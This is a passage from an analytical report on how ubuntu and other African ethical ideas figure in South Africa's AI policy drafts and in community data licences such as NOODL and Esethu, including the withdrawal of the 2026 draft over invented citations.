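Until a legislature goes further, African values are most likely to affect decisions about AI through ordinary data protection law. Tech Labari counts 35 African countries with such laws, about twice as many as have AI strategies, although few of their regulators can audit an algorithm. A Zimbabwean or Kenyan regulator could already interpret a word like "fair" in light of ubuntu or *utu*. Magaya wants Zimbabwe to introduce a bill within a year to create its AI regulator. If the government does, the drafters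 will have to decide whether "collective well-being" entitles a person refused a loan and her family to a hearing, or allows the regulator to disregard them.

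## South Africa's AI policy, 2024 to 2026

Ubuntu seems more likely to become a duty in AI policy in South Africa than in any other country. South African judges have cited ubuntu since 1995, and Parliament made it one of the objects of the Child Justice Act. But the government's AI policy framework of August 2024 doesn't contain the word, and its much longer draft policy of April 2026 contains it only twice. The minister withdrew the draft after 16 days because some of the works in its reference list don't exist.

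### The 2024 framework

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) has about 12 pages of text. It sets out twelve "strategic pillars", from training to cybersecurity, each with a one-line aim and a few short actions. It proposes no regulator but raises the possibility of an AI Act.

The framework names no African ethical idea. It comes closest in its last pillar, "Promotion of Cultural and Human Values", which calls for AI that promotes well-being, equality and sustainability. The pillar also calls for officials to involve "diverse stakeholders" so that AI matches societal values, but it does not specify those values. The contents page lists only the first nine pillars and omits this one.

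The department's method of analysis may partly explain the omission. It used the Futures Triangle, a planning tool from the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah that sorts the forces acting on a country into the push of the present, the pull of the future and the weight of the past. The department listed only obstacles under the weight of the past: the digital divide, historical inequities, institutional inertia and outdated regulation. An inherited ethic that might guide AI has no obvious place in such a scheme. The department used the same triangle again in 2026.

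### Two mentions in 86 pages

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April, after Cabinet approved it for public comment. The department based the draft on the framework, 32 submissions about the framework, and consultations within government. It has six pillars, divided into 14 "building blocks". Its stated vision is "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa".

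Both mentions of ubuntu are in the fifth pillar, on cultural preservation and international integration. They appear on pages 66 and 67, in a building block with the same title as the framework's last pillar.

On page 66, the department describes projects in which universities and start-ups would make AI products that reflect South African culture. It calls ubuntu "the base for the projects", through interdependence and a sense of community responsibility. The surrounding text discusses preserving languages, art and music, and translating between the country's 12 official languages.

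The list of policy interventions includes an entry on page 67 headed "Ubuntu as a beacon and a lens". The department describes ubuntu as a philosophy of interdependence, community and shared responsibility that "provides the guide for AI policy" on dignity, fairness and social equity. AI systems guided by it would benefit society at large and be built around transparency, less bias and accountability. The department also asks that AI serve the common good, respect diversity and promote everyone's well-being.

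This account of ubuntu is better than the African Union's because it links ubuntu to dignity and diversity, as South African judges have done, and doesn't rank the community above the person.

The ubuntu entry is the only one of the six on the list that assigns no duty to anyone. The other five give the state tasks such as curating datasets, building translation tools or funding research on underserved languages. The ubuntu entry covers transparency, bias and accountability, which are already in the OECD Principles, so a ministry could do everything it describes without drawing on ubuntu.

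Both mentions of ubuntu frame the department's proposals but aren't the basis for them. The sentence on AI that promotes well-being, equality and sustainability is almost identical in the 2024 framework, which didn't mention ubuntu. The new tasks around it, on languages and heritage, come from an interest in preserving culture and don't need an ethical theory. The department also wants "context-specific ethical frameworks" for South Africa, but asks that they match OECD and UNESCO standards.

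The department doesn't explain how ubuntu got into the text. The reference list includes 28 submissions, from organisations such as Microsoft, Huawei, the Ethics Institute and a children's law centre at the University of Pretoria. Any of these organisations, or an official, might have suggested it.

### Where the draft's ethics come from

The department lists six "key principles of responsible AI": fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The list doesn't include ubuntu. Microsoft has long published the same six, in the same order, as its own principles. The department doesn't credit Microsoft, and Microsoft's submission doesn't prove that the list came from the company, but the six principles didn't originate in South Africa.

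The department borrows openly from other sources. It quotes a long passage from the OECD Principles when it sets out its objectives. It takes the idea of risk tiers from the EU AI Act, and it wants to apply the EU's rules on risk assessment by online platforms. Its support for start-ups draws on Singapore and Canada. The department's claim that global trends "slightly influence" the policy considerably understates their influence.

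The draft relies more on the South African Constitution than on ubuntu. In the foreword, the acting director-general bases the policy's new measures on the Constitution and its Bill of Rights. An early section lists, by number, the constitutional rights that AI "must not be used to violate".

Strangely, that list leaves out the rights to life, housing and access to courts, among others. The policy mentions them only as rights that AI may be used to advance. The omissions have no legal effect, because the Constitution protects these rights whatever a policy says. AI could threaten some of them, since a police drone could endanger life and software that picks tenants for eviction could endanger housing. Perhaps the drafters thought such threats were unlikely. The Constitutional Court's best-known judgments on ubuntu concerned the death penalty and evictions, so a drafter who had started from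 those cases would hardly have left out life and housing.

### Seven new bodies

The department proposed seven bodies to govern AI, compensate people or monitor services:

| Body | Main task | What the department left open |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate policy and track progress | Whether it would be a state entity or a more independent non-profit company |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness | What powers it would have |
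| AI Regulatory Authority | Check compliance, audit systems and certify them | How it would divide certification with another oversight body in the same draft |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge AI decisions and get redress | Whether its rulings would bind anyone |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people and organisations that AI harms | Who would pay into it |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety and write guidelines | Which dangers it would study first |
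| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Use AI to track the efficiency of services | What data it would collect, and who could see them |

The draft itself does not quite settle the arrangements. It calls the regulatory authority a "Regulatory Council" on the page where the list of bodies ends. A further forum would coordinate existing regulators, including those for data protection, competition and telecommunications.

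The monitoring centre would use AI to monitor how efficiently services run "in each sector of government and society", rather than monitor AI itself. Elsewhere the department proposes combining data from different sources into a "complete security and activity view". This raises the same worry about surveillance that MISA Zimbabwe has about Zimbabwe's plans, and the department gives no specific limits on what the centre may collect. The draft's general privacy promises would apply, but a citizen can't tell from them whether the centre may keep a record of her clinic visits.

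The safety institute would mostly deal with cybersecurity and social harm, judging by the surrounding passages of the draft, which cover hacking, deepfakes and advertising that manipulates children. The department touches on loss of human control elsewhere. It says some highly capable models pose unpredictable risks and need their own regulatory thresholds, and that critical systems should have "built-in safety brakes" and always remain under human control. It doesn't connect any of this with ubuntu.

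### Does any provision pass the test?

These are the provisions most likely to contain a distinct requirement:

| Provision | Checkable duty on a named actor? | Missing from the OECD, UNESCO and EU texts? | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance fund | Barely | Yes | The Road Accident Fund |
| Ombudsperson | In part | The office is, but the right to a remedy isn't | Existing law and foreign practice |
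| Intergenerational equity | No | No | Sustainable development; the Constitution |
| Redress for historical inequality | In part | In part | The Constitution |
| *Batho Pele* in public services | In part | Mostly not | Public service policy from 1997 |

#### The insurance fund

The department wants something like South Africa's Road Accident Fund for harm from AI in cases "where liability is difficult to determine". The fund uses a fuel levy to pay people injured in traffic accidents, and it can pay even when a driver flees and nobody can trace the car.

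Suppose a clinic uses AI to read chest X-rays, and the system misses a patient's tuberculosis. The clinic blames the developer, the developer blames the clinic's old scanner, and the patient is too ill to work. A court might take years to decide who was responsible. The fund could pay her in the meantime, or if no court could decide.

None of the three international texts requires such a fund. The duty to create it can just about be checked by seeing whether a fund exists by the 2027/28 financial year, when the department planned to carry out all outstanding measures. The department names the Road Accident Fund as its model rather than deriving the fund from ubuntu. That scheme goes back to a 1942 statute on compulsory motor insurance. In 2017, the European Parliament had already suggested a fund for damage caused by robots.

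People claiming from the Road Accident Fund usually have to show that a driver was at fault, but the patient with tuberculosis can't show that anyone was. The fund's debts have also exceeded its assets for many years. An AI fund based on this model would need a different rule about fault and a reliable source of money, and the department proposed neither.

Ubuntu could have supported the proposal for a common fund. The department defines ubuntu partly as "shared responsibility", and the fund would share the cost of harm that nobody can trace to one wrongdoer. But the definition comes 13 pages after the detailed proposal, and nobody connected it to the fund.

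I think ubuntu would change how the fund works, because a fund that only sends money lets the company avoid the person it harmed. Showing that change would be more informative than adding a sentence to connect the two. In *Dikoko*, two judges thought ubuntu favoured an apology and a repaired relationship over a large award. A fund based on that idea could require the clinic and the developer to meet the patient and explain what they know before it pays on their behalf. An inspector could check whether the meeting took place. None of the three international texts includes such a requirement.

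#### The ombudsperson

The ombudsperson would let "affected individuals" challenge decisions that AI made or influenced. Much of this right already exists. The Constitution entitles people to fair administrative action, and to written reasons when that action harms their rights. The Protection of Personal Information Act restricts important decisions based solely on automated profiling. The main advantage of an ombudsperson would be that people could complain without paying for a lawyer, which matters a good deal in a country as unequal as South Africa.

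The department justifies its proposed ombudsman on grounds of transparency and accountability, so the proposal doesn't derive from African ethical traditions. Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman in 1809, and many countries have since copied the idea. UNESCO already asks that victims of biased AI have a remedy, though it doesn't require a separate office.

The ombudsperson's mandate is also designed entirely for individuals. In many South African townships, several families live in one yard and share an electricity connection. If a city's software wrongly flags the meter for tampering and cuts it off, the account holder is clearly an affected individual. The tenants in the backyard rooms also lose power, but they may have no contract with the city and no standing to complain. A rule based on ubuntu could let anyone who depends on the connection complain. This would give the office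 a duty that an individual right of review leaves out, and would need only one extra line in the mandate.

#### Future generations

The department calls intergenerational equity a "central pillar" of the policy, but it isn't one of the six pillars. The draft uses the term only in the foreword and the section on objectives. It doesn't require any ministry to assess a system's effects on people not yet born, or assign any body to represent them. The closest practical measures deal with the electricity and water that data centres use.

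Cabinet also said that the policy should distribute the benefits and risks of AI evenly "across society and generations", in a statement quoted by ITWeb, a South African technology news site. This aim is demanding, and hard to apply without some view of what people living now owe to later generations.

African philosophy has such views, including the one Mensah and van Wynsberghe apply to pollution from AI, but the department relied on sustainable development. The Constitution would have been an even more obvious source, since it gives everyone the right to have the environment protected for present and future generations.

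#### Redress for apartheid

Redress is the part of the draft most specific to South Africa. The foreword refers to an "imperative to redress historical inequalities", and the department blames apartheid for unequal access to education, jobs and technology.

The policy is less clear about what anyone would have to do. One passage proposes a "Just AI" approach, which would focus on fair access to opportunities and bring economic and environmental rights into AI governance. The department labels this an option. It says the policy "advocates for" Just AI, but it uses the same words for regulation by broad principles and for regulation by guardrails, so it is unclear whether the department prefers one approach or wants all three.

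The plans for government purchasing are more concrete. The department wants legal exemptions that would let the state buy AI directly from small firms and from start-ups led by women or young people, and an auditor could check how often it did so. But the Constitution already allows the state to favour people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, including when it buys goods and services. A court asked to uphold such a purchase would rely on that provision and would not need to invoke ubuntu.

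The department could have based a good argument for ubuntu on the word's history in South African law, which it entered through a passage about reparation after apartheid. The department could have asked what a ministry owes to a community that an earlier government removed from its land, before the ministry uses AI to allocate land there. It recommends AI for "smart land and resource allocation", but does not mention consulting the people concerned in that part of the policy.

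#### Batho Pele

The strongest duty with an African name is that AI in the public service "must exhibit the principles of *Batho Pele*", Sesotho for "people first". This duty isn't about ubuntu either, but *batho* is the plural of *motho*, the word for "person" in the Sesotho version of the ubuntu proverb. The government adopted eight *Batho Pele* principles in 1997, including consultation, courtesy, openness and redress.

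This duty applies to a clear group, and parts of it can be checked. A citizen could ask, for example, whether a department consulted anyone before replacing its call centre with a chatbot. But the principles resemble those of other public service reforms of the 1990s, such as Britain's Citizen's Charter, and the international texts already cover most of them. To show that the duty comes from an African ethic and doesn't just have an African name, the department would have to explain what putting people first requires of an AI system that a good customer service policy doesn't.

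#### Personal data as a public good

One passage does put the community first, though it doesn't mention ubuntu. The department says that data which are neither private nor regulated should be a public good, a common argument for open data. It then extends this to local personal data, which it says provide market intelligence and "must be treated as a public good".

This contradicts the draft's chapter on privacy, which promises strict enforcement of data protection law. The department also proposes to compensate public institutions for their contributions but doesn't mention the people whose data they hold. A follower of Gyekye would object that the proposal ignores the individual's rights, and a follower of Metz would ask how it shows any concern for that person, though a careless reader might call it communal.

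### Money and staff

The seven bodies would need auditors, lawyers and engineers, and the government had not found the money to pay them. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies said in its explanatory note that it planned to begin designing the bodies and to "secure funding" in the 2026/27 financial year. It also described the country's circumstances as "resource-constrained" and admitted that existing regulators often struggle to keep up with AI and that skilled people leave the country.

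The policy proposed phasing the work in and sharing resources. Rules for unacceptable and high-risk uses would come before rules for everything else. Some of the new bodies could share the commission's premises, and the commission and the ethics board could be non-profit companies with only partial public funding. Existing regulators would do much of the supervision, and each sector's strategy would need targets and a budget for them.

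Much of this is sensible, but it is only a partial solution. Sharing an office saves rent but doesn't increase the number of people who can audit an algorithm. It may also weaken the ombudsperson, who would have to hear complaints about AI while working inside the office responsible for promoting its use. The choice between a state entity and a non-profit company also affects independence, since a board that depends on private donors may hesitate to criticise them.

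The department had planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, but the draft came out ten days after that year ended.

Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) was more optimistic, describing the draft's progress towards Cabinet as a decisive shift from high-level principles to concrete regulation. The list of institutions partly supports that view. But the department said it had deliberately used open-ended phrases such as "establish guidelines/standards", and called the draft a "work-in-progress". Most of the rules that would bind companies had yet to be written, including any that might be based on ubuntu.

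### The withdrawal

On 24 April 2026, the news site News24 reported that the draft's reference list included fictitious academic sources, which experts believed an AI system had invented. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that as many as six of the 67 references were invented.

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft two days later, on 26 April. SAnews, the government's news agency, quoted him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility (*Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control, and by late May the department had suspended two officials while it investigated.

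Many people had had a chance to notice the problem. According to Baker McKenzie, by February the draft had passed the government's socio-economic impact assessment and all the committees of directors-general had agreed to it. Cabinet then approved it for publication. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from Malatsi's explanation in September.

The formal withdrawal took longer. On 5 June, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the president's office, announced that Cabinet had approved it. According to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), she said this would allow the policy to be reworked so that it achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. A gazette of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety", effective that day. The 60-day public comment period had formally run until 10 June, although the minister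 responsible for the draft had abandoned it in the third week.

#### Did an invented source support the ubuntu passages?

Neither mention of ubuntu in the draft cites any source, invented or real. The draft's 24 footnotes are all on the first 21 pages and mostly support definitions of AI and machine learning. The list at the end doesn't connect its entries to particular passages, and none of its 67 titles contains the word "ubuntu".

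An official might still have relied on an invented article about South African ethics without citing it. AI might also have written some of the text, since Malatsi's statement dealt only with the citations. Both possibilities would be hard to check from the published draft.

The passages have a different weakness. They ignore real sources. By 2026 the department could have cited three decades of Constitutional Court judgments and a growing literature on ubuntu and AI, much of it by people working in South Africa, but the reference list contains none of the judgments. The disagreement between Menkiti and Gyekye appears in those judgments in practical form, and reading them might have prompted the department to say how the policy would treat a person whose interests conflict with the community's.

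The withdrawal itself was about credibility. It gives no evidence that ministers had changed their minds about ubuntu, or about the seven bodies.

### The redraft

The department appointed a seven-member panel to repair the policy. According to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026), the panel was to review the text, recommend changes or deletions, and replace the flawed citations. The news site MyBroadband reports that an internal team would help with the drafting because the department wanted to keep a prominent role. Staff of the department that produced the first version are therefore helping to rewrite it. This is hard to avoid, since the department has to carry out the policy, but it leaves most of the independent checking to the panel.

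This arrangement doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider ubuntu. A reviewer checking for bad citations will find none on pages 66 and 67 and may leave them unchanged. But the panel can also recommend revisions, so it could recommend replacing the "beacon" wording with a task for a named body, or deleting it.

Under the original timetable, the new draft would reach Cabinet in November 2026 and the public in January 2027. Mzekandaba's *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (2026) reports that Malatsi still hoped to finish in the 2026/27 financial year to avoid a long period without a policy. By September, according to Schutters's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026), he was promising only that the draft would reach Cabinet by the end of that year.

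In late October, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. The financial year ends on 31 March, so the government is very unlikely to finish the policy within it. If ministers again allow 60 days for comments, the final version will probably not appear before mid-2027.

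The 30 November deadline has passed, but outsiders can't judge the result because the text stays unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026). TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in November, officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it. Secrecy before a Cabinet decision is normal in many governments, but it fits poorly with an ethic of discussion and consensus, and it was outside readers who found the mistakes in the last draft.

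After a week-long visit to Silicon Valley with a delegation of about 300, President Cyril Ramaphosa gave the government 90 days to write an AI action plan, separate from the policy, with four immediate priorities (Mzekandaba, *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, 2026). The plan is due in late February 2027, so it may be finished before Cabinet sees the policy. Because the visit was partly meant to attract investment, the plan will probably focus more on data centres than on people's obligations to one another.

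At the November meeting, the committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which could matter more than either document. If Parliament listed ubuntu among the Act's objects, as it did in the Child Justice Act, judges could use it to interpret every duty the Act imposes. Members would still need to write at least one duty with ubuntu in mind, for example by letting the tenants in a shared yard complain when software cuts off their power.

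## Communal rules for African data and research, 2017 to 2026

Outside government, African communities, lawyers and engineers have written rules that are more specific than anything in the national strategies. San communities in South Africa wrote a code for researchers, and two teams wrote licences for recordings of African languages. Outsiders can check whether much of what they ask for is being done. Neither the code nor the articles explaining the licences cite ubuntu.

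### The San Code of Research Ethics

The San are indigenous peoples of southern Africa whose ancestors lived by hunting and gathering, and scientists have studied them for generations. Three South African San groups, the Khomani, the !Xun and the Khwe, wrote a code of ethics for researchers with help from the South African San Institute and TRUST, an EU-funded project (Social Science Space, 2017). The San Council launched the code in Cape Town on 2 March 2017, according to GroundUp's *San Council launches code of ethics for researchers*.

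In the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017), the San complain of geneticists who avoided their leaders and researchers who photographed breastfeeding mothers, offered bribes, or broke a promise to show them a study before publication. They also accuse companies of profiting from San knowledge of plants without sharing the benefits.

The code has four values: respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care. Some of its demands, such as protecting privacy, apply to any decent research. Others concern the community as a whole:

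- Researchers must approach the San before starting, and the San must have a say at every stage.
- Researchers must explain their purpose, their funding and any later changes in plain language.
- They must discuss benefits with the San. These may include training, joint research, or work as translators and assistants.
- Their care must extend to participants' families and surroundings.

The San Council manages a protocol that covers research from the first idea through approval to publication. Researchers and the San are meant to work out the first idea together. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who worked on the code until he died in 2016, asked researchers to come in through the door, not the window.

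The code isn't law, but the San plan to use dispute resolution against researchers who break it and may refuse to work with those researchers' institutions again. In extreme cases they may publish names in a "black book". These sanctions should work fairly well on a university that wants to work with the San again, but a company that already has the recordings it needs loses little.

Contracts can also apply communal values to companies. According to Global Code of Conduct's *Africa*, the code's values feature prominently in the 2019 Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement, the largest deal of its kind between an industry and holders of traditional knowledge since 1992. The agreement requires the rooibos tea industry to pay a levy to Khoi and San communities, who can act on a missed payment more easily than on a lack of respect.

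It is less clear how much the code adds to existing research ethics. *The San Code of Ethics Versus International Ethical Guidelines* reports interviews with 12 biomedical researchers in South Africa, who saw important similarities between the code and two international guides to medical research. The study also reports San people's views on community involvement, although the interviewees were researchers. The code adds more to the international AI texts. UNESCO asks for respect for Indigenous Peoples' control of their data, but an AI laboratory could follow that advice without submitting each stage of a project to the San Council.

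### Two licences for African languages

An open licence gives everyone permission in advance to use a work, usually free of charge. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that this is unfair when users have very unequal resources. In a story based on their conversations with African researchers, a group spends months building a dataset for 20 languages, and its funder releases the work under CC0, which waives all rights. A large technology company has the computers and staff to use the data first, and it builds a translation tool that local schools can't afford.

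Okorie, Omino and colleagues launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in Dakar in September 2024. Okorie teaches law in Pretoria, and Omino works at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Their licence builds on the Creative Commons licences but sets different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains that a "developing country" is any country the World Bank doesn't classify as high-income. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit chosen by the community sharing the data, such as money, access to computers or a role in building the product.

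The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners developed the Esethu Framework, whose name is isiXhosa for "ours". Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, describe a licence under which research use is free and non-African companies pay for commercial use. A company counts as African if it is headquartered in Africa or majority African-owned. Other organisations with strong ties to the continent can ask for a waiver. All proceeds must fund new datasets in isiXhosa or another African language.

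| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher in Nairobi | Free, but must share changes on the same terms and keep the data in developing countries | Free, but must share changes on the same terms |
| Researcher in London | Must provide a benefit first | Same as in Nairobi |
| Start-up in Johannesburg | Free, with disputed limits on where it can sell | Needs a commercial agreement, but pays no fee |
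| Start-up in Bangalore | Same as in Johannesburg | Must pay a fee |
| Company in London | Must provide a benefit first | Must pay a fee |

Accounts of the licence disagree about sales. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries can't sell products made from the data to their own communities. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, published by CIPIT, the centre that helped develop the licence, also describes commercial use as limited to markets outside the developing world. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. If the designers' description is right, a Kenyan start-up could sell an app in its own language in Paris but not in Kisumu. Kenyans wouldn't have to pay for a product built on their own speech, but they might never get it.

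Esethu also has a drafting problem. The licence extract that Rajab and colleagues print forbids commercial use without a separate agreement, but their comparison table names a Creative Commons licence that allows it, which a foreign company would naturally prefer.

### The first two datasets

The first NOODL dataset covers Dholuo, which four to five million people speak, mostly in western Kenya. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025), 59 speakers recorded 26,091 clips, about 51 hours of speech, on smartphones in October and November 2025. They read aloud sentences on subjects such as farming and health care. Mozilla Data Collective gives no results for speech models trained on the recordings. In April 2026, Tarkowski described NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset.

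The licence requires a benefit before use, but Mozilla Data Collective's page for the dataset says only that users from developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit Dholuo speakers. It suggests scholarships, translation tools and support for local businesses. The page is stricter on sharing, forbidding users to share the dataset again even though the licence allows sharing within developing countries.

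The Esethu dataset is smaller. Eight isiXhosa speakers, four women and four men, read articles from a government magazine for a total of ten hours, and the team paid them a market rate. Rajab and colleagues used most of the recordings to fine-tune an existing speech model. The model's word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31%, so it still got almost a third of the words wrong. The improvement shows that the recordings are usable, but the test used 40 minutes of speech from two people, so it gives little evidence of how well the model would work for isiXhosa speakers in general.

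Their forecast for the fees is much too optimistic. They project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but they assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. A year's income would then be about 16% of the original cost, enough for less than two extra hours at the same price. They report no actual income from fees.

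### A speech model for a bank

Suppose 200 isiXhosa speakers near Mthatha, in the Eastern Cape, record 100 hours of speech for a local university. A London company trains a speech model on the recordings and sells it to a South African bank, whose customers can then check their balances by phone in isiXhosa.

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act would cover the recording and its transfer to London. If the university relies on consent, each speaker must agree voluntarily to a specific purpose that she understands. She can later ask to see or correct her data, or withdraw her consent, though removing her voice's influence from a trained model may be hard. The Act doesn't entitle her to a share of the sale or give her neighbours a say, even though the model can process their speech too.

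Under the OECD and UNESCO AI principles, the company should check that the model works for rural and older speakers, protect it from attack, keep records and give callers a way to challenge mistakes. It should also tell callers that they are talking to a machine, which the EU AI Act would require if the company sold the system in Europe. These duties mainly protect the bank's customers. UNESCO's "responsibility of solidarity" comes closest to helping the people around Mthatha, but it applies to countries, not companies.

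**A communal licence.** If the university had released the recordings under Esethu, the company would have to sign a commercial agreement and pay a fee, say R400,000. All of it would fund new recordings, so some speakers would get more paid work, but nobody would receive a dividend. Under NOODL, the community could instead ask for something it needs, such as free use of the model at local clinics.

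| Owed to | Data protection law | International principles | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each speaker | A valid legal basis, security, access and correction | Privacy | Credit "where possible" |
| The community | Nothing | A general appeal to share benefits | A fee that funds new recordings |
| The bank's customers | Protection of their own data | Notice, testing and a way to complain | Nothing |

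The company would still need to follow data protection law and the AI principles, because neither licence protects the bank's customers.

NOODL also requires anyone who shares an adapted version of the dataset, such as a corrected set of transcripts, to use the same terms. Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data, so the company might be able to keep its model private.

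A Cape Town company would owe much less. Esethu would waive the fee, and NOODL would require no payment. But NOODL, as its designers describe it, would not allow the company to sell the model to a South African bank.

### Who speaks for the community?

The San have a council that researchers can approach, which solves much of the problem but not all of it. Most San live in Botswana and Namibia, and even in South Africa the code commits San leaders to respecting local structures, such as the associations that hold land in common.

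Millions of people who share a language usually have no such council. IsiXhosa has about eight million native speakers, so the eight people in the Esethu dataset can hardly represent them. In Kenya, "community representatives" helped choose the licence and create the Dholuo dataset, but Mozilla Data Collective doesn't explain who selected them. None of the dataset's 59 speakers was 60 or older, though older people often know a language's stories best. The Carnegie Endowment lists several groups that might count as the community behind African language data, including the owners of traditional knowledge, linguists, African data scientists and people who post online. These groups may disagree, for example when a storyteller wants to restrict recordings that a data scientist wants to release.

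NOODL's designers offer a "split sheet", on which contributors agree at the start who did what and record each person's share. This helps with credit and payment, but speakers of the language who didn't contribute aren't on the sheet. Tarkowski thinks NOODL also needs a trusted institution to manage access for the community. He accepts that a licence can't force a community to involve its members in decisions, but hopes doing so will become a norm.

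The representatives' claim would be easier to defend if they spoke only for the people who made the recordings, much as a cooperative speaks for its members. The licence would then protect contributors without implying that everyone who speaks Dholuo or isiXhosa had consented.

Dissenters still have some choice under the licences. A Dholuo speaker who dislikes NOODL can record herself for Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer project, which releases its Dholuo speech under CC0. She can also refuse to record anything, but she can't stop her neighbours from recording the language, even though it is hers too.

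It is harder for contributors to change their minds, as one of the Mthatha speakers might want to do on learning that the bank also uses the model to chase debtors. Rajab and colleagues explain that contributors to Esethu assign their data irrevocably so that the dataset stays intact. Contributors keep their moral rights and can use privacy law to ask for corrections or limits on use. This is a reasonable way to keep the dataset stable, but it fits poorly with the framework's promise that speakers will retain ownership over how their language is commercialised.

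The San Code requires both individual consent and community approval. A San woman can therefore refuse to join a study her leaders support, but the code has no procedure for one who wants to join a study they have rejected. Gyekye, who gave individual rights and the community equal standing, would probably want her to be able to appeal.

### Fees, loopholes and enforcement

Because of the waiver, Esethu's fees shouldn't deter most African developers. But a company can qualify just by having its headquarters in Africa, so an American company might avoid the fee by setting up a subsidiary in Johannesburg. Rajab and colleagues also define African ownership inconsistently, as a majority stake in one passage and as the largest shareholding in another. A start-up with 40% African ownership could meet the second definition but not the first.

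NOODL's division by income has a different gap. Tarkowski points out that companies in China, home to some of the largest AI developers, don't owe the benefits that American companies owe. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, users there would still have five years to comply. Lelapa AI argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world because power is also unequal within the Global South, and Esethu makes that separation. Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one option and suggest that some kinds of data may need their own terms.

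Companies can also get Dholuo speech data from other sources. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours under CC0, although volunteers have validated only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces another openly licensed collection that includes Dholuo. Google's African partners keep ownership of the data they collected, but an open licence gives them little bargaining power over later users.

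Tarkowski replies that some friction is useful. A company that has to negotiate a benefit must meet the people whose speech it wants to use, while anyone can download an open dataset without knowing those people exist. He adds that NOODL isn't necessarily meant to scale. This is a good defence if the licence is meant to secure recognition, but it won't raise much money if few companies use it.

Enforcement abroad is the hardest problem. If the London company signed a commercial agreement and then didn't pay, the dataset's owners could sue for breach of contract. If it downloaded the recordings without telling anyone, the owners would first have to find out, and then probably bring a copyright claim in a country whose law may allow AI training without permission. Few language communities could afford the lawyers. Okorie and Omino concede that licensors may be unable to trace people who break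 the terms. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for all developers who use other people's datasets.

### What a government could adopt

A government could avoid much of the difficulty of enforcing licence terms abroad by regulating the buyer. In the Mthatha example, the bank is in South Africa and already has a regulator. A law could forbid banks and public bodies from buying a speech model unless the seller documents where its recordings came from and proves that it has met the licence terms. The London company would then have to meet these requirements to sell to the bank.

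Several other clauses would translate into law fairly easily:

- **Community approval.** A research permit could depend on approval from a recognised body such as the San Council, with an appeal for individuals.
- **Reinvestment.** Companies could owe a fee that a public fund must spend on the language they used, with published accounts.
- **Contribution records.** Anyone publishing a speech dataset could have to keep a split sheet.

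South Africa's Biodiversity Act already provides a model for the reinvestment rule by requiring companies to share benefits when they use traditional knowledge of plants. The waiver for African companies would be harder to adopt. It might breach trade agreements that forbid favouring local firms, and it has more to do with the data sovereignty claims in national strategies than with how a company treats speakers.

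The licences are grounded in equality, property and contract. Okorie and Omino rely on *Blind SA* (2022), in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law must take account of how differently it affects people with visual disabilities. They argue that open licences should likewise take account of the gap between a Kenyan start-up and a technology giant. Rajab and colleagues start from unequal market power and borrow from NOODL and a Māori licence based on guardianship. The payment duties in both licences are checkable and missing from the international texts, but they don't count as distinct requirements because nobody derived them from an African ethical value.

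The San Code has a better claim to draw on an African ethical tradition. It requires researchers to seek approval out of respect for the community as well as the individual, and it presents this respect as a San value. But that value isn't ubuntu, and Metz's definition of African ethics centres on Bantu-speaking peoples, who don't include the San.

Ubuntu could still supplement the licences by giving a reason to benefit people who never recorded anything. Copyright protects a recording but not the language in it, so a rule based on property offers them little. On a relational view, the speakers near Mthatha learned isiXhosa from parents and neighbours, who therefore helped make the recordings possible. A legislature that accepted this view could require the London company to provide its model free to every public clinic in the Eastern Cape, whether or not the patients had contributed their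 voices.

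## Africa in global AI safety talks, 2023 to 2026

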